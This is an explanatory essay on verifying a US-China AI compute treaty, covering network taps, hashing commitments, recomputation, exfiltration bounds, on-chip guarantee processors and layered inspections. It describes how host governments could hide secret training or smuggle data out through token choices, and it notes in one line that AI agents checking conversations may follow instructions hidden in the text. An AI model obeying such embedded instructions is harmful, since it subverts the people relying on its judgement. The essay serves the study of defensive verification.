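One objection is that a body able to lower a limit can also raise it. Scher and colleagues answer that the United States and China must both agree to any lasting change, which protects the limit as long as one of them wants to keep it. This requirement doesn't protect the limit if both want to relax it, for instance because their AI companies are losing money. The other parties could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

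The veto also lets either government bring back the old, outdated number by doing nothing, because an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless both approve it. A country with unusually efficient training methods would have a good reason to do so. The technical body can let particular projects exceed the limit if its head considers them safe, as might happen with medical research or self-driving cars. These exceptions are easier to keep than emergency changes, because they stand unless one of the governments objects.

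A safer design would reverse this. The threshold would fall on a schedule, and the technical body could lower it faster unless both governments objected. Any increase or exception would need public approval from both governments. Governments might refuse to give an international body that much power over their industries. The IAEA's board did tighten its reporting rule in 1992 without amending a treaty, but Iran later stopped applying the rule.

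### Military and intelligence sites

Under MIRI's draft, military data centres must be declared and must obey the compute limits. The draft lets the technical body choose different monitoring for sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, but insist that somebody must still verify that these sites are not training dangerous AI.

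The veto weakens this too. If the technical body decided that it could not verify an army data centre and ordered the host to switch it off, the host's government could veto the decision under the draft's general rule. The site would then keep running, and the coverage factor for everything inside it would be close to zero.

Negotiators could set a fixed quota of chips for such sites and let inspectors count the chips without seeing what they run. The quota would have to apply regardless of which ministry owned the building. Otherwise, a government could evade the quota by transferring a commercial data centre to its army, as the Soviet Union transferred divisions to its navy.

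The safe quota of unmonitored chips depends on the limit. An army with 1,000 unmonitored H100s could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month, but would need eight years to break a limit of 10^26. With a quota of 100 chips, breaking the stricter limit would take most of a year, but so few chips would be of little use to a modern army. Governments that want large secret data centres may therefore have to accept a higher limit for everyone, or let foreign inspectors see some of what those data centres are running.

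## Checking what runs inside a rival's data centre

Inspectors who have counted every chip in a data centre know how much the host could compute there, but not what it is computing. The host can use the same chips to answer customers' questions during the day and train a banned model at night without changing the hardware.

Verifying some rules would take more than counting chips or operations. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya imagines the United States and China letting companies run only models on an approved list. The two countries might also forbid some uses of approved models, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. An approved model doing forbidden work would be the hardest violation to catch, because the chips, software and model would all look normal.

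The host owns the chips and the building, employs the staff and chooses the software. Cankaya assumes that the host's government and all its companies may be cheating together, and that the inspecting party may be trying to steal the host's models, code and customer data. Neither side will rely on a chip that the other supplied. Under a US-China agreement, each country would be the host at home and the inspecting party abroad, so each would worry about cheating abroad and theft at home.

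### Why logs and chip certificates are not enough

Data centres already keep logs of the jobs they run. But a log is only the host's own declaration, and the host could leave out a training run or record it as something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, though a careful cheat would choose a more plausible story.

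They divide the problem into four checks:

- The declared work happened as the host described it.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared data centres.

A host needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the weakest one largely determines how well the whole system works. Satellites and sales records help detect undeclared sites. The other three checks depend on what happens inside the building.

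Some AI chips can run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign a certificate that the result came from that program. Chipmakers call this Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

Such certificates work well between parties that both trust the chip's manufacturer, but rival governments don't share that trust. A Chinese inspector who reads a certificate from an Nvidia chip in Texas has to believe that Nvidia did not help the US government forge it. The host also has physical possession of the chip and can attack it in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such features as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own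 versions of these features and those of its competitor AMD.

Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's design puts the checks on the cables instead of in the chips. It relies on hashing, a calculation that turns any record into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the record. A party that hands over the code commits itself to the record's contents without revealing them, so engineers call the code a cryptographic commitment.

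Suppose American inspectors are monitoring a Chinese data centre, and a customer asks a chatbot there to translate a contract.

1. The request reaches a group of servers through an optical fibre, and the translation leaves the same way. A device called a network tap copies everything that passes. It cannot tell the translation from the other traffic.
2. The tap computes a code for each batch of traffic and sends the Americans only the codes. A glass splitter gives the Chinese side the same signal. The Chinese compute the codes from their own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
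3. The Chinese side stores the traffic, along with a list of what each batch contains.
4. Days or months later, the Americans choose some codes at random, and the Chinese side has to produce the matching records.
5. The records go into a sealed environment inside the data centre. It holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the records against the codes.
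6. Each cluster runs the declared model again on the customer's request and compares the result with the recorded translation. This is recomputation. Other software then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, one short answer leaves the environment, and both sides see it.

A matching code proves that the host has not changed the record since the tap saw it. A successful recomputation is strong evidence that the declared model produced that translation from that request. Because the host cannot predict which records the inspectors will choose, it has to keep all of them accurate. The Americans learn whether the sampled records passed and the codes of any that failed. They do not see the contract, the customer's name or the model.

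The recomputation needs fast AI chips, which neither government can fully trust. Cankaya proposes pairing each fast machine with a much simpler device that its owner can secure. The simple device holds the recorded answer and sends only the question to the fast machine. A compromised fast machine can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding error depends on the order in which they add the numbers. The same model can therefore give slightly different results on different machines. Reproducing a result exactly requires the host to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together.

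The codes can reveal the data they cover if each one covers too little. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider a chatbot that sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens. If each code covered a single token in a predictable format, the inspecting party could compute all 200,000 codes in advance and read the answers by matching them. The remedy is to put at least ten tokens in each message, or to cover many messages with one code.

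### Secret work that never reaches the cable

A secret job that sends no data past the tap leaves no record there. Cankaya would address this partly by accounting for the hardware's time and memory. If declared work explains nearly all the computing the chips could have done, little capacity remains for secret jobs.

Inspectors could also fill a server's memory with random data and request pieces of it at unpredictable times. Reading from local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If the server returns every piece fast enough, it has no spare memory to hide a model. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can distinguish data held in the server's own memory from data fetched from another server.

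Training is harder to check than chatbot traffic. During a training run, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, and little of it needs to leave the building. Inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or sample the data on the very fast cables inside it. This is a serious problem for an agreement like MIRI's, which mainly limits training.

### Guarding the exits

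Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway at the edge of the data centre, through which all its traffic would have to pass. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret jobs from getting out, which would make most such jobs pointless even though they could still run.

A host might try to hide results in ordinary traffic, for example in the timing of messages or in the technical fields that computers fill in freely. The gateway would send messages on a fixed schedule and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides had helped to generate. That leaves the model's own answers as the main hiding place. The hidden capacity is

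B = r × b

where r is the number of tokens leaving per second and b is the number of bits per token that inspectors cannot explain. A completely free choice of token can carry about 17 bits. Existing methods of recomputation reduce b to about 0.1, because they have to tolerate small rounding differences. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens each per second could still leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, with every chip busy and the host controlling every answer. Exact recomputation would push b towards zero.

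*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, makes b the centre of the scheme. The inspecting party picks an output at random, and the host has to show that a permitted computation would have predicted it well. In the standard measure of information, a token to which the permitted model gives probability q carries

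−log₂ q

unexplained bits. That is one bit if q is 50% and about 0.01 bits if q is 99.3%. This approach suits imperfect recomputation, since a small rounding difference adds a little to the total instead of looking like a lie.

The ICML proposal offers three ways to recompute an output without exposing secrets. The host could run the computation inside an enclosure that the inspecting party controls, or the inspecting party could run it inside one that the host controls. The host could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used.

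Zero-knowledge proofs are one of the few verification methods in this field whose computing time has been measured. In an experiment that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small language model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, a rate of about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 of these chips, serving a fleet of 200,000, could check enough requests each day to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips. But these proofs do not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, and they cover only the traffic that the taps recorded.

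Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the gateway would need about €22.5 million of hard drives to store a year of traffic from 100,000 chips, less than 1% of what such a data centre costs. They deliberately chose inefficient storage, so the real figure could be much lower. They have not built the gateway, only simulated it in software. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion.

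### A checker beside every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), or flexHEG, proposes putting a "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure with the AI chip, so that checking happens much closer to the computation. In one version, the processor would control the chip's connection to the network. It could count a training run's operations across many chips, and the parties could update its rules later.

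A guarantee processor could detect a secret job even if the job sent nothing out of the building. But fitting one to every data-centre chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would also need new designs for the hardware around the chip.

Early flexHEG proposals went further by having servers block forbidden work. Unlike the other mechanisms here, a lock like this could keep restraining the host for a while after inspectors left. It would also give a rival some power over the host's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power, but a government might still refuse to run its economy or its army on machines that foreigners could help switch off.

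### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and sorted the options into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | Readiness | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Limited versions exist, but are probably hackable | A flaw in the chip, or a manufacturer that helps the host |
| Network taps | Taps exist for other purposes; the strongest versions need new hardware | Traffic that avoids the tap, or encryption without a shared key |
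| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | The sensors could be simple, but methods of analysis are unfinished | Hidden work that fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | A small, loyal and closely watched team |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Good counterintelligence |

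A power meter can reveal a good deal about a chip's work when the operator isn't trying to disguise it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who is, and derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing a given power record allows. Such a limit is useful if the agreement can tolerate some undeclared work, but less useful if a small amount of compute is enough to do harm. The amount needed to do harm falls as training becomes more efficient.

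The verification layers that depend on people need the least new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, and any of them might have noticed a violation. This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a secret project would need fewer people than when those lists came out.

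If the layers are independent, their chances of detecting a violation combine as

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Three layers that each detect a violation half the time would together detect it 87.5% of the time. Evading one layer can also expose the host to another, because a host that tampers with chips needs engineers to do it, and one of them might report it.

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which is fair for technical flaws, since a trick that falsifies a power meter's readings won't deceive a whistleblower. The layers are much less independent if the host stops cooperating, because inspectors need its permission to maintain taps, read sensors, check chips for tampering and interview staff. Whistleblowers could still come forward, but without the regular private meetings that would make it easier. Only national intelligence gathering would continue much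 as before.

### Why all of this needs guards

One cable that bypasses the tap would defeat the tap completely. So might a radio transmitter, or a signal sent through the power lines. Cankaya therefore makes physical security a condition of the design. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch:

- who enters the data centre and which machines they touch;
- the wiring of the taps;
- the outside perimeter;
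- any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers.

Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the splitters, sensors and seals. They could check a splitter with a microscope because it is only glass fused to glass, but a microscope can miss a malicious change inside a chip. Cankaya aims to keep leakage below kilobits per second and does not expect to block every hidden signal.

Monitoring a data centre with network taps and guards resembles the arrangement at Votkinsk, where Americans measured every large railcar at the gate but also had to patrol the fence. Both depend on the host's cooperation. If the host sends the guards home, the taps may keep working, but nobody can tell whether all the traffic still goes through them.

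A host that ended access would also keep most of the evidence. The inspectors would have months or years of codes, but they could learn nothing from them without the host's records. Iran had a similar advantage after 2021, when it let cameras keep recording but kept the footage. If the inspectors returned, they could use the codes to detect any change the host had made to old records, but the codes would not cover the period when nobody was guarding the cables.

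### False alarms

A code might fail to match because the host lied, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory, or the checking software made an error. The three clusters in the sealed environment might produce different results for similar reasons.

Suppose inspectors check 11,000 requests a day, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. That produces about 11 false alarms a day, or 4,000 a year. If one request in 10,000 breaks the rules, the software will also flag about one real violation a day, so only around one alarm in 11 will be real. Reducing false alarms to four a year would require an error rate of about one in a million.

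Because malfunctions can cause mismatches, a host can dismiss a real violation as another malfunction. If the inspecting party instead treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement won't last long. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had banned weapons in 2003 as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

The inspecting party could also use false alarms to leak information. It could make its cluster disagree with the others, and the resulting failure would send one bit out of the sealed environment. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

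Errors are least likely in the simplest checks, such as whether a record matches its code or whether a model is on the approved list. Judging whether a conversation was part of a fraud is much harder. Cankaya would give that job to AI agents, which can misread an innocent exchange or follow instructions hidden in the text. Rules about how people use a model will therefore produce many more disputes than rules about which models they run.

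Baker and colleagues recommend responding in stages. The inspecting party could ask for an explanation, then investigate the case, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Penalties would come last. This gives an honest host several chances to explain a fault, but it also gives a dishonest host more time.

### What exists and what is still a design

Many of the parts needed for these checks work in other settings. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to record and time-stamp network traffic. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden signals from fast network traffic. It uses a reprogrammable switch, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would need something harder to tamper with. Nuclear researchers built machines that measured radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only a yes-or-no answer.

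Exact recomputation has also made progress. Cankaya reproduced the rounding of a small open model in software, though the method is not yet efficient. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a leading model's output repeatable, and it reports little loss of speed.

The complete system is still a design. Nobody has built the gateway, and the ICML proposal only outlines a prototype. Cankaya's paper leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them. It is a working draft that invites experts to find mistakes, and it describes its own section on threats as under-developed.

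Experts may find many flaws in the new designs. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The new designs try to avoid that problem by letting each side check the other's machines with its own. The approach is sensible, but until skilled attackers have tried to break a working version, there is little evidence of how well it would withstand attack by a government.

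### Verification within a few years?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years if serious efforts are made toward that goal". They judged such rules unverifiable in July 2025, when they wrote, but verifiable after five years of serious work. One of their schemes would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and run confidential analysis in a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

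They deliberately chose a hard version of the problem, in which developers could spread training across many small data centres, algorithms would improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

Daley (2026) argues in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Tools that are good at detecting a banned training run are also good at inferring a rival's secrets from harmless-looking data. A host that fears this will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the host's fear of spying.

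Daley's remedy is "filterability". The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley thinks no one has shown that this can be done for AI computing against a hostile state.

Cankaya's design aims largely at filterability, and it answers part of the objection. A single yes-or-no result a day conveys at most 365 bits a year, far too little to steal a model. The splitters also let the host see every signal the inspectors receive. The pattern of codes could reveal more, since their number would show how busy the data centre was unless the taps filled quiet periods with dummy traffic. Guards and inspectors would also see the building itself. No treaty can control what a rival's intelligence agency infers by combining all this with satellite images and hiring records.

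Past missile inspections suggest that Daley's cycle can be avoided. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk improved the inspection while showing only a missile's length and diameter. Joint tests could show whether AI monitoring can be as selective, and Daley recommends holding them before governments settle their negotiating positions. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) likewise draws on nuclear experience to urge technical preparation now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Panda also warns against planning for the worst case, but that advice is hard to apply here because most of the technical designs start from the worst case.

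Inspectors also need to detect a forbidden run quickly. Daley points out that if they detect it only after the host has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but no warning. A daily audit would be fast enough for a month-long run, but too late to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could exceed in seven hours.

Harack and colleagues' forecast looks reasonable for a working demonstration, since Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Protection against a determined government will probably take longer. Harack and colleagues also assume a serious effort, which had barely begun when they made their forecast. Funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and announced an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. Even with a finished system, governments would have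 to decide how much undetected cheating they could accept, as Khrushchev and Kennedy had to decide how many inspections were enough.

### Assessors inside AI companies

An AI company could accept a much simpler kind of checking by letting an outside organisation's staff work inside it and publish what they find. The company would probably insist on the right to remove trade secrets from their reports.

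Outside readers would then see the assessors' conclusions but could not check how well the evidence supported them. They would have to trust the assessors' judgement, much as governments would have to trust the answer from a sealed environment. If the company also limited the assessors to an agreed list of questions, even good assessors could miss a problem outside the list.

An assessment that a company agrees to by choice would test little of what a hostile host might do. But the assessors could borrow one tool from the treaty designs and publish a cryptographic commitment to their unredacted report. If the company released the redacted evidence years later, readers could confirm that nobody had altered it. Until then, they would still have to trust the assessors.
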